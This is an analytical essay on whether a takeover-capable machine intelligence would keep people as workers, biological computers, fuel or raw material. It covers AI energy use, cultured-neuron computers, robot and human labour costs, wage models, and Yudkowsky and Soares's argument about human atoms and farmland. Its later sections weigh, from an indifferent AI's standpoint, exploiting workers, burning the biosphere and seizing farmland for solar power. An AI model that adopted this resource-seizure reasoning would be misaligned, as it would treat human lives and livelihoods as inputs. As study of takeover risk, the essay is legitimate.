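A newborn can't do sums, judge a plan or pedal a generator. At an average of 97 watts, roughly what a growing person needs between birth and 20, the food for one adult contains

97 W × 20 years × 31.6 million seconds = 61 billion joules,

or about 17,000 kilowatt-hours. The machines would have to supply this again for every person they raised.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar point on 20 February 2026, when an interviewer in New Delhi asked him about AI's energy use. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he replied, citing twenty years of life and all the food a person eats in that time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a grown person uses to answer the same one,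 and said AI had probably already caught up on that basis.

The remark drew two kinds of criticism. TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* called it bizarre, because the model also uses a vast amount of energy in training before it saves anyone a few minutes. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, objected to equating technology with human beings, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports. Vembu's objection is moral, so no energy figure could answer it. TweakTown's point about training can be checked with arithmetic. Training a leading model takes 50 gigawatt-hours, which equals the energy in the food for 2,900 childhoods, or 7,400 if a power station had to burn the food to make that much electricity. If the machines needed only one worker, raising a person would take far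 less energy than training a model. If they needed tens of thousands, the model would take less, because all its copies share the same training.

Altman also counted the energy used by the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, whose survival and discoveries produced the people of today. But language models learned from what those people wrote, so that energy should be counted for both humans and models, or for neither.

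Adults don't work all the time, either. After 17 to 19 hours awake, people do about as badly on tests of attention and reaction as they do at the drink-driving limit in many countries, so the machines would have to let them sleep. Suppose a person lives to 80, works from the age of 20 to 70, and is awake for 16 hours a day. A lifetime's food contains 245 billion joules, and the person is available for about 1.05 billion seconds, so each available second takes 233 joules instead of 97. On the simplest count of the brain's operations, this reduces a person's efficiency from 0.7–7 trillion operations per joule to 0.3–3 trillion. Chips are also idle at times, but they don't need years of upkeep before they can start work or after they stop.

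### What hardware needs

Computers need upkeep too, and large ones break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty processors or their memory caused about half. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 per cent of its chips a year, but many were probably less serious. The system still spent over 90 per cent of its time on useful training, because software saved its progress regularly and restarted the job on working machines.

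By this measure, people are more reliable than chips. In a rich country, about one in a thousand 30-year-olds dies each year. A body also heals cuts, mends bones and replaces its red blood cells about every four months, while a chip with a broken circuit stays broken. Most of the brain's nerve cells last a lifetime. The big cloud companies expect a server to last only five or six years, although they often replace working chips with better ones.

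Cooling is easier for chips than for people. NVIDIA designed its Rubin systems to run on cooling water as warm as 45 °C, a temperature that would kill a person. Some data centres shed heat by evaporating large amounts of water, and a report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites found that 56 per cent of data centres still use this method in some form. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will instead fill its cooling system with 8 million gallons and recirculate the water. That is as much as 33,000 people need in a year at NASA's minimum of 2.5 litres each a day.

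Hardware's weakest point is its dependence on factories. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and a new factory that uses them costs around $20 billion. If the factories stopped and 9 per cent of chips failed every year, fewer than 40 per cent would still work after ten years. People can reproduce without factories, and a pregnancy takes about 320 million joules of extra food, half a per cent of what the child will eat by the age of 20.

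Altman hopes to give data centres something like this ability. Constantin (2026) reports that in October 2026 he described robots that would build more data centres, and thought "self-replicating" ones were within reach. Nobody has built one, and the robots would also have to build chip factories, power stations and more robots. Until they could, a machine intelligence would depend on people to run its supply chain, so it would have more reason to keep them working in factories than to keep them in pods for their body heat.

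Once a factory is built, making a chip takes much less energy than raising a person. NVIDIA estimates that producing a board with eight H100s releases about 1.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 165 kilograms per chip. If all of this came from generating electricity, at half a kilogram per kilowatt-hour, making one chip would take 330 kilowatt-hours, a fiftieth of the food energy it takes to raise an adult. The estimate leaves out the energy used to build the factory, but that is spread over millions of chips.

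### Neurons on a chip

Most of a body's upkeep supports organs that don't compute. A machine that wanted living neurons (nerve cells) might therefore try to keep them alive without the rest of the body. The Australian company Cortical Labs already sells a computer, the CL1, that does this. It contains a dish of human neurons growing on electrodes and a small life-support system that controls the temperature and gases and filters out waste.

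According to Jacobs, in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, technicians make the neurons from adult donors' skin or blood cells. They turn these cells into stem cells, which can develop into any tissue, and then use chemical signals to turn the stem cells into neurons. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cortical Labs and Honda, describes the rest of the process. The researchers freeze the young neurons after 30 to 40 days, thaw them when needed, and place 200,000 on each chip, sometimes on a layer of astrocytes, the cells that support neurons in the brain. The culture then needs 60 days at body temperature to mature, during which the researchers replace half of its nutrient liquid three times a week.

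A computer sends information to the neurons by applying small pulses of current through some of the electrodes. It can vary which electrodes it uses and the strength and rate of the pulses. It reads information out by counting the spikes near other electrodes. The CL1 has about 60 electrodes for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so each electrode picks up only a tiny sample of the activity.

The company first attracted wide attention with DishBrain, an earlier system that it connected to the video game Pong in a study published in 2022. The position of the stimulation indicated where the ball was, and activity in two groups of electrodes moved the paddle up or down. The neurons received a short, regular burst of pulses when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random pulses when it missed. The method rests on a theory that networks of neurons change in ways that make their input more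 predictable. The cultures adapted within minutes, according to *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unconventional computers. Cortical Labs claims on its website that the neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong", but they remained poor players, and their learning depended on signals that people had chosen.

In early 2026 the company showed a CL1 playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. The game ran on an ordinary computer, which turned events on the screen into pulses and the neurons' spikes into moves. Jacobs says a unit costs $35,000, or $20,000 each for a rack of 30. The neurons live for up to six months in good conditions, according to Jacobs, while the same kind of cell can last 80 years inside a person.

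Cortical Labs is now installing the units in data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* reports 120 units for a site in Melbourne and plans for as many as 1,000 in Singapore. The first 20 went on display at the National University of Singapore on 6 August 2026. NUS Medicine (2026) promised computing with "only a fraction of the power required by digital computers", but gave no figures. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as years or decades away from competing with ordinary chips.

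### Power per neuron

Zhou and colleagues measured the power of 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, close to the 25 watts the company quotes. The number of neurons is less certain. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, who tested a CL1 over the internet, put it at about 800,000 in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026). TechSpot gives 200,000 and notes that coverage from the time of DishBrain had larger numbers. The lower figure has better support, because Zhou and colleagues describe putting 200,000 cells on each chip, though they don't report how many survived.

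A brain runs 86 billion neurons on 20 watts, or 0.23 billionths of a watt each. For a CL1 at 25 watts, the power per neuron is

25 W ÷ 200,000 = 125 millionths of a watt,

about 540,000 times the brain's figure. With 800,000 neurons it is still about 130,000 times as high. Some ordinary chips do better. *Temporal-adaptive Weight Quantization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) lists a million artificial neurons per watt for Intel's experimental Loihi 2 chip, compared with 8,000 to 32,000 living ones for the CL1. But an artificial neuron is much simpler than a living one, so the comparison says little about how much each system can compute.

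Nearly all the CL1's power goes to the apparatus. At the brain's rate of power use per neuron, its 200,000 neurons need only about 47 millionths of a watt, roughly two millionths of the total. This may explain why Hon Weng Chong, the founder of Cortical Labs, said the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator. A solar calculator also runs on a tiny fraction of a watt, so his statement could be true of the cells, but it is false of the box that keeps them alive. A body uses only five times as much power as its brain, whereas the CL1 uses about half a million times as much as its neurons.

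The proportion would improve if many cultures shared a heater, a pump and a computer. At present, a machine with as many neurons as a human brain would need 430,000 CL1s, which would cost $8.6 billion at the rack price. They would draw nearly 11 megawatts, enough to run about 4,300 Rubin chips and the data centre equipment that supports them. Someone would also have to replace the neurons every six months. A living human body supports the same number of neurons on 100 watts, which makes it by far the best life-support system for them that anyone has.

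### Useful work per joule

Low power consumption is an advantage only if the machine does useful work. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, notes that a full rack of CL1s draws 800 to 1,000 watts, while a dense rack of AI chips can draw more than 100,000. These figures don't measure how much useful computation each rack does.

Nobody has published a fair benchmark of useful work per joule for cultured neurons. Zhou and colleagues argue that one isn't yet possible, because neurons don't do arithmetic and nobody knows exactly how they compute. But two published experiments include enough detail to estimate the energy used per finished task.

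Schottlender and colleagues tried to teach one CL1 culture to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They shrank each picture to four by four pixels, used one electrode per pixel, and gave the neurons a reward or a punishment after each answer. In the best session, the system was right 95.6 per cent of the time. However, a conventional program interpreted the spikes, and it had already reached 91.9 per cent before the feedback began, so the neurons' learning added at most a few percentage points. Accuracy was much lower with other ways of encoding the pictures. It also fell to 50.6 per cent with four digits, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

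A session of 1,000 pictures took about three hours. At 22.7 watts, that is

22.7 W × 10,800 s ÷ 1,000 = 245 joules per picture,

and twice as much if we include the three hours of rest that followed. A formula that multiplies each of the 16 pixels by a fixed number and adds up the results should do the job at least as well, and the cheapest chip can calculate it with less than a millionth of a joule.

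Zhou and colleagues gave their neurons a harder task and tested them more thoroughly. A simulated animal had to find food on a six-by-six grid, and the culture received a signal indicating whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, ahead, or to the right or behind. Spikes near three groups of electrodes determined whether the animal turned left, turned right or moved forward. The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of settings on 26 cultures over 4,000 hours and found 12 combinations that worked consistently. In the best 1 per cent of tests, the animal's move matched the signal 39 per cent of the time in the first round and 53 per cent in the fifth, while chance would give 33 per cent. Dishes without neurons showed almost no improvement, which is good evidence that the living cells did the learning.

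With the best settings, the cultures scored 18 to 25 per cent higher than a small artificial neural network that had the same amount of practice. The network needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up. Learning from little experience is an advantage where experience is scarce or expensive, and Cortical Labs now advertises its machines mainly for such uses. In a simulation, however, extra practice takes very little time or computing power. When the researchers let the artificial network practise for up to 1,000 rounds, it reached about 75 per cent of the maximum score.

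With the best settings, each step took a culture 6 to 12 seconds, including the feedback, so 150 steps took 15 to 30 minutes and used 20,000 to 41,000 joules. An artificial network with eight hidden units is small enough that a laptop could probably run all 1,000 rounds in about a minute, using some 2,000 joules. So the neurons needed less practice but perhaps ten to twenty times as much energy, and the artificial network would probably have played better by the end. Cultured neurons may improve, since engineers have had decades to optimize chips but only a few years to work on cultures.

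### Neurons without people

If living neurons turned out to be useful, a machine intelligence could grow them without keeping people. Stem cells can divide indefinitely, so a little skin or blood from one donor could supply neurons for as long as the machines needed them. The young cells can be stored for years in liquid nitrogen without food. They also have no muscles to feed, and the machines would not need to simulate a world to pacify them.

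However, a dish of neurons can't replace a person's judgment or skill. The neurons in a brain form an organized structure as the body develops, and they spend years learning through the senses. The cultures have had neither this development nor this learning, which is one reason they struggle to distinguish four digits. A machine intelligence would still need a particular person for what that person knows, but not for low-upkeep biological computing.

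Larger cultures would need more elaborate life support, because oxygen can diffuse only a few tenths of a millimetre through living tissue before the cells use it up. That is far enough for a thin layer on a chip. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) describes the small balls of neurons that CL1's competitor FinalSpark uses instead. These tend to die in the middle if they grow too large. A piece of tissue the size of a brain would need blood vessels, a pump, and something to do the work of the lungs, liver and kidneys. The machines would then have to rebuild much of the body, but they could leave out the skeleton, the skin and the muscles, which use about a fifth of a resting person's energy.

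## Would people be worth keeping as workers?

A machine intelligence in 2026 would need people to build its chips, maintain its electricity supply and replace its broken parts. It would soon stop running if they stopped working, but it would gain almost nothing from keeping them in pods. Whether people would remain worth keeping as workers depends on how well robots can do the same work and how much the robots cost.

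### What machines still need people for

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's processors, employs more than 80,000 people. ASML, whose machines print the chips, employs more than 40,000. One of these machines has about 100,000 parts, and ASML's engineers travel to the chip factories to assemble and maintain it. Power grids also need people. Workers still wind the coils of large transformers mostly by hand, which is one reason buyers often wait two years or more for a transformer. Repair crews go out after storms. Several thousand builders worked at once on OpenAI's data centre in Abilene. A finished data centre needs far fewer people, but someone still has to replace the chips that fail. If everybody stopped working, many power stations would run out of fuel within weeks, and the data centres would stop too.

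Some AI systems already hire people directly. In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents advertise physical jobs and pay whoever does them. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was low and paid someone to bring more.

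There was much less work than the number of advertisements suggests. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* found more than 160,000 people on RentAHuman and only 81 agents offering jobs. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing. By December the site claimed over 787,000 profiles, but profiles are easy to create and many may never have led to a job. The company says on the website of its investor Y Combinator that its customers include an AI-managed laundromat, as well as AI and robotics firms that want data from the physical world. Some of the people hired may therefore be helping to train robots that could replace them.

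### Robots in 2026

The average price of humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. This was partly because Unitree began to sell a smaller model in 2024. However, over 60 per cent of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. Robots learn acrobatics in simulations, where they can practise a movement many thousands of times, but they fall over when a real floor has a kerb that the simulation lacked.

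Factory trials give a better idea of what robots can do. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen Kuavo robots at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, handled more than 60,000 parts in a year and succeeded over 98 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent, a robot fails once in 50 attempts, or about once every half hour. Each part takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. The robots ran for around 1,000 hours. At their usual pace, 60,000 parts would take about 600 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for the whole group, which is about what one full-time employee works in six months.

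At BMW's factory in South Carolina, a robot called Figure 02 spent 1,250 hours over eleven months on a single operation, loading 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a rate of about one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that such robots slow down or stop when a part or its position changes, and that nobody has yet published evidence of one paying for itself on a factory line.

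The best public cost figures come from Agility, which leases its Digit robot for about $102,000 a year. Citing the company's filing, Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, reports that a Digit costs $17 an hour if it works two ten-hour shifts six days a week, and $51 an hour if it works a single 40-hour week. Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, and assumes that the robot gets as much done in an hour. But Rojas reports that it currently takes about two humanoid robots to match one person. Two Digits cost $34 an hour even on the longer schedule, so the worker is still cheaper.

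Agility's Digit robots have worked about 65,000 hours for customers in nearly three years, as much as eleven full-time people would. Krishna reports in *Agility Robotics Becomes First US Humanoid Robotics Company to Go Public* that Agility's 2025 revenue was only $1.8 million, over half of it from five robots bought by one of its investors. The company has since reported an order for 1,000 robots at more than $300 million over three years, provided that it delivers them on time with the promised features. That is about $100,000 per robot per year, so even a customer ordering 1,000 pays nearly the full price.

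### Trade with a machine that is better at everything

Even if robots become faster than people at every job, human work could still be valuable because of comparative advantage, an idea economists usually credit to David Ricardo. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they would give up less other work to do it than anyone else would, even if others are better at the job.

In this made-up example, a robot and a person can each spend an hour making circuit boards or packing crates:

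| | Boards an hour | Crates an hour | Boards given up per crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Suppose robots are scarce, so their owners keep them busy making boards, which sell for $5 each and bring in $100 an hour per robot. A robot can pack ten crates in half an hour, but its owner loses $50 worth of boards. A person needs an hour to pack the same crates. If the owner pays the person $30 to do it, the owner is $20 better off, and the person earns six times the $5 they would get by spending that hour making a board. Both gain, even though the robot packs twice as fast. At that wage, a person earns $240 in eight hours, which easily covers food at $40 a day.

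The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better, as long as something, such as the supply of chips, limited the number of AIs. A reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that human work may be worse or take too long to arrange. Few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and explaining a job to a person may take longer than the AI needs to do it. These drawbacks would reduce what an owner would pay for human help. Wages would fall much further if robots stopped being scarce.

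Suppose that factories can now build as many robots as anyone wants, and that a robot costs $8 an hour including its purchase, power and repairs. Owners will keep adding robots until an hour of a robot's work earns only $8, by which time a board sells for 40 cents. Packing ten crates by robot then costs

½ hour × $8 = $4,

so nobody will pay a person more than $4 to do it. The table hasn't changed, so the person still has a comparative advantage in packing and still earns more from it than from making boards. But eight hours of packing now brings in $32, and food costs $40. An owner who spent the $40 on robots would get five hours of work and 100 packed crates, while the person packs only 80.

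A machine intelligence that cared only about output would therefore keep a worker only while

value of the work > value of the best other use of what keeps the worker alive.

Cheap robots might make food cheaper too, but crops need land and energy, and the robots' owners would want both. Smith acknowledged that AI could push up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He expected governments to prevent this by limiting AI's use of resources or taxing its owners. As the reply points out, people would then rely on politics for their food, and comparative advantage would no longer guarantee it.

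At today's prices, people pass this test easily. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, measured by what the money would have bought in the United States in 2021. If a person lives for 80 years and works for 50 of them, a lifetime at that level costs about $5 for each day of working life. A leased Digit costs about $290 a day. Even if it did twice as much in a day as a person, robot labour would have to become about thirty times cheaper to match that $5. An employer who has to pay $30.50 an hour will switch to robots long before then, but machines that controlled people would not have to pay them a normal wage. If prices kept falling as fast as Unitree's average did, robot labour would become thirty times cheaper in a little over five years, although that average overstates the trend because of the smaller model.

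### What happened to horses

Horses show what can happen to living workers when machines can do their jobs. Engines at first created more work for horses, because railways needed horse-drawn wagons to carry goods to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose about sixfold between 1840 and 1900. It peaked at about 26 million in the 1910s, then fell as farmers and hauliers bought tractors and trucks. By 1960 about 3 million were left.

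Unlike tractors, horses heal, reproduce, can live on grass, and can find their own way home once experienced. But a farm horse ate every day of the year and worked only about 1,000 hours, while a tractor burned fuel only when it was running. Around 1915, growing feed for horses and mules took about 90 million acres, roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, or three and a half acres per animal. A farmer who bought a tractor could grow crops to sell on that land instead. Horses were also slow to replace. A mare carries a foal for eleven months, and the foal isn't ready for heavy work until it is about three. A factory could build thousands of tractors in that time.

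Horses healed on their own and produced their own replacements, which saved their owners money on repairs and new animals, but they still cost more overall than engines. People also heal and have children, and the same comparison of total costs applies to them. The United States has 6 to 7 million horses today, more than in 1960, but mostly because people enjoy riding, racing and showing them.

Wages could follow a similar course. In a talk published as *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects automation to raise wages until it passes some threshold, after which they would collapse. A worker whose pay has risen with each new machine could therefore wrongly expect the next one to raise it too, just as an observer in 1900 might have misjudged the prospects of horses.

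### Why people might differ from horses

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that AI won't replace people as engines replaced horses. He considers engines and horses nearly perfect substitutes, meaning that an engine was better than a horse by about the same factor at every job. AI may be a thousand times better than a person at programming and only twice as good at something else, which leaves more room for people to specialise. Unlike horses, people can also use new tools, such as tractors. And because people own the machines, they can spend the profits on things that other people provide, such as teaching or restaurant meals, whereas horses had no money to spend on each other's services.

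Critics of Tabarrok's argument replied that a buyer doesn't need a perfect substitute, only a cheaper one. Horses had some advantages over engines, such as steering and repairing themselves, but farmers still replaced them with engines. The supply of workers also can't grow as quickly as the supply of AI when demand rises, because a new worker takes about twenty years and a new copy of a program takes minutes. Tabarrok accepts that his argument doesn't guarantee high wages. He worries most about fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which would take many jobs without making everyone much richer.

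Matthew Barnett, whom Tabarrok was partly answering, calculates wages from a standard formula for a country's output in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*:

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1.

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents determine how much each input matters. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is proportional to

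A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c.

Barnett treats AI that can do any job as additional labour. Suppose that the exponents on labour, capital and land in the production function are a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and that AI multiplies labour a thousandfold. If nothing else changes, the wage falls to 1,000^(−0.4), or about 6 per cent, of its previous level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by only half, because land is the only input that hasn't grown. Doubling productivity, A, would then restore the wage.

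Barnett therefore thinks that faster invention could keep wages high for many years after AI can do every job. But invention can't make up for the shortage of land for ever. Even at 1 per cent growth a year, productivity would multiply by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, starvation reduced the number of workers whenever wages fell too low, which set a floor under wages. AI workers don't eat, so the floor would fall to the cost of running them. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His formula treats human and AI labour as interchangeable, which Tabarrok disputes, but robots that could do any physical job would weaken Tabarrok's objection.

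Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, asks whether computing or useful work will run out first. In his model, every problem is worth the same once solved, and AI can solve some share of them. While computing is scarce, people who solve problems save computer time and are paid for it. If there is more computing than work and AI needs no human help, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. But if each job still needs a human, human time is scarce and people receive all the income. Garicano's example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet demand for them is now higher than ever, partly because of legal liability and the variety of real cases.

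Firms can also create new work for AI by turning vague needs into well-defined problems. If each solved problem is worth a dollar, AI solves 80 per cent of them, and defining each one costs 30 cents, firms earn an average of 50 cents per problem. They therefore keep finding uses for computing, and it stays scarce. If defining a problem costs 80 cents or more, they stop. Garicano concludes that people will lose their work as horses did only if AI can work alone, there is more computing than work for it to do, and new problems cost too much to define.

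This makes a collapse in employment less likely, but a job may still not pay enough to live on. It follows from Garicano's equations that a person who knows less than the AI earns

wage = price of computing × (1 − h × (1 − z)),

where z is the share of problems the person can solve alone and h is the computer time that each request for help takes. With computing at 50 cents, z at 0.5 and h at 0.1, the wage is 47.5 cents. So this person always earns less than the computing that could do the same job, however cheap that becomes, and the model doesn't include the price of food. It also assumes that the millionth new problem is worth as much as the first, which keeps the price of computing from falling very far.

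Computing is scarce for now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading AI agent at once. Running day and night, these copies would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time workers, while the world workforce is about 3.6 billion. But the same chips could run billions of copies of smaller models, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year.

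People with another income could survive on wages below subsistence. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil predict in *Life after work* (2025) that full automation would make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because they could live on investments and other income. The three founded a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this view. Their prediction depends on people keeping their property. A machine intelligence that had taken control and was indifferent to people would have no reason to pay them dividends.

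### People as a means to an end

Even an AI that wanted something people produce might not want people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI. They are answering researchers who hope that an AI with the right interests, such as truth or beauty, would value people as a source of them.

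Yudkowsky and Soares take symmetry as a neutral example. An AI that loved symmetry might not protect people, even though they are symmetrical and make symmetrical things, because it could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. They make the same point about *The Matrix*: "There are more efficient ways of generating heat and electricity." Even if only people could satisfy the AI's strange notion of symmetry, it would do better to breed or clone the most symmetrical ones and keep them alive with as few resources as possible.

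Chickens, unlike horses, are still useful to people, but their lives are worse for it. Nobody has found a cheaper way to make eggs, so farmers keep billions of hens, many of them in cages. Breeders have also made meat chickens much heavier. When researchers raised different strains on the same feed, a chicken of a 1957 strain weighed 0.9 kilograms at eight weeks and one of a 2005 strain weighed 4.2 kilograms. Some modern birds grow so heavy that they can hardly walk. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens, not from the demand for cheap eggs. They expect that people, too, would be safe only with an AI that cared about them directly.

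The argument is strong against the hope that usefulness would guarantee people a good life, but weaker as a prediction of what an AI would do early on, when it may not yet be able to build a better alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about cattle. Beef takes a great deal of farmland, but farmers still raise cows because making meat without them is a hard engineering problem. A machine intelligence that could design a better worker than a human would likewise have to employ humans until it had the factories to build one.

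A machine intelligence that depended on human workers would have reason to treat many of them tolerably well. Unlike a hen laying eggs in a cage, an engineer who maintains chip-printing machines needs years of education, specialised tools, colleagues and a working supply chain. If the machine wrecked human society to get cheaper labour, it would probably lose its supply of new chips.

Nobody knows how long this would last. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded a robotics laboratory in California, told Hindustan Times that within two years a robot could assemble others like itself. He has an interest in saying so, and a robot that puts together finished parts would still depend on people for its motors and chips. City News Service expects humanoid robots to take at least eight more years to do skilled jobs in car factories, such as welding and fitting wiring. People are already helping to speed up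 this development by recording their work, which gives robot makers the data they need to train their machines. Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, pays people to wear sensors while they do their ordinary jobs, and sometimes covers a worker's entire salary in exchange for the recordings.

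## Sunlight, land and atoms: what people have that an indifferent AI could use

Once robots can build chips, power stations and more robots, a machine intelligence has no use for human labour or body heat. That would not by itself make it harm anyone, since it could leave people where they are. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect harm anyway. The AI neither hates nor loves people, he writes, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

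The sentence comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter Yudkowsky wrote for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He had a draft by 31 August 2006, the date on a Korean translation. The idea had already come up on a mailing list in March 1999, when a correspondent doubted that a superhuman AI would care about anything as ordinary as its supply of atoms. The philosopher Bostrom (1999) replied that if the AI were even slightly better off with people's atoms than without them, everyone could die, unless its makers had taken care to make it ethical.

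Taken literally, the sentence means that the AI would use human bodies as fuel or raw material. It can also mean that the AI would take what people need to live, such as land and sunlight, and that people would die without it. This second kind of harm, displacement, doesn't require the AI to have any use for human bodies.

The idea that an AI might use people for their atoms is easy to confuse with *The Matrix*. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Caruso asked how an AI might use humans as an energy source, having read the idea somewhere in the work of AI safety philosophers. One commenter suggested that Caruso was thinking of the film, and added that AI researchers do talk about an AI using people for their atoms. The commenter called that idea "also kinda dumb" and said it would take a "fanatical doombot" that consumed all the matter on Earth.

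Yudkowsky's chapter allows both meanings. He imagines an AI that could use molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. People would survive only if the AI chose the new arrangement with them in mind. That matter includes bodies, but also soil and air. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) is clearer. It describes the danger as being that "human survival requires scarce resources" for which AIs may have other uses, giving solar, chemical and nuclear energy as examples.

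### Bodies as fuel and raw material

An AI that burned people once would at least avoid the main defect of the film's pods, because it would not have to feed anyone. Scaled down from Cole's average man to perhaps 55 kilograms, the average weight when children are counted, a body contains about 500 million joules. For everyone alive, that is

8.2 × 10^9 people × 5 × 10^8 J = 4.1 × 10^18 joules.

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so in 34 seconds it takes in as much energy as is chemically stored in all human bodies. People use that much energy, from all sources, in two and a half days. Burning the bodies would yield less, because a body is mostly water and evaporating it takes about a sixth of the heat.

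A human body holds as much energy as 20 kilograms of coal. A power station could turn it into about 55 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth $5 or $6 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. An AI that had to find and overpower each person could easily spend more than that.

Bodies are no more valuable as material. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that living things contain about 550 gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon, most of it in plants. Humanity contains 0.06 gigatonnes, about one part in nine thousand. The air holds some 900 gigatonnes, and limestone holds tens of millions of gigatonnes. If an AI's nanotechnology used carbon as its main building material, as some designs do, people would be a minor source of it.

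Bodies are nearly useless for making chips. About 93 per cent of a person's weight is oxygen, carbon and hydrogen. A person contains about a gram of silicon, while a tonne of ordinary rock contains about 280 kilograms. A body contains about a tenth of a gram of copper, so all of humanity would supply 820 tonnes, which the world's mines produce in about twenty minutes.

In a 2023 essay on why an indifferent AI would kill people, Soares made the case for burning the rest of the living world as well. He recalled that a square metre of the biosphere, burned, gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, and he warned that he hadn't checked the figure for years. It holds up fairly well. By Bar-On's estimates, the land carries about 470 gigatonnes of living carbon, or 3.15 kilograms per square metre, and burning plant matter releases about 40 million joules per kilogram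 of carbon:

energy in living things: 3.15 × 40 million = 126 million J per square metre

one day's sunlight at the ground: 185 W × 86,400 s = 16 million J per square metre.

The ratio is therefore about eight on land. It is just under three over the whole planet, because the sea holds little living matter, and much of the remainder is microbes deep underground that would be hard to burn.

So the whole biosphere contains about two days' worth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and the AI could burn it only once. Soares replies to this kind of objection that the AI can use both the biosphere and the Sun. That makes sense as long as burning the biosphere yields more energy than collecting it takes, which is probably true of a forest. Even a small early boost might matter, since an AI that planned to settle other galaxies would reach more of them by starting sooner. But the AI would have hardly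 any reason to want human bodies in particular, since they would supply only 34 seconds of the two days' worth of energy.

### Farmland

The land that feeds people is worth far more. The world has about 4.8 billion hectares of farmland, a third of it crops and the rest pasture, which is about 0.585 hectares per person. Suppose an AI covered one person's share with solar panels of ordinary efficiency, in a place where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night:

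5,850 m² × 200 W/m² × 0.20 = 234,000 watts.

The same land supplies the person with 97 watts of food, so panels would produce 2,400 times as much power.

This figure is too high for a real solar farm. Panels need space between them for access and to avoid shading each other, northern Europe gets little more than half the sunlight assumed here, and some pasture is steep or stony. The figure also excludes the cost of making the panels and storing power for the night. Working solar farms average about 10 watts per square metre of site. At that rate, a person's share of farmland yields 58 kilowatts, which is still 600 times the power supplied by the food and enough to run 23 Rubin processors with their supporting equipment.

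At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would be worth about $50,000 a year, while burning the person would bring in about $5 once. An AI that wanted energy would therefore have a much stronger reason to take the farmer's field than the farmer's body.

People could live on much less land than they do now, because farmers use most of their land to raise animals. About 270 square metres of good wheat would feed one person, supplying 97 watts. The same plot would produce 2.7 kilowatts as part of a solar farm. That is about a twentieth of the solar power given up to feed a person at present, but still 28 times the power the person gets from the food.

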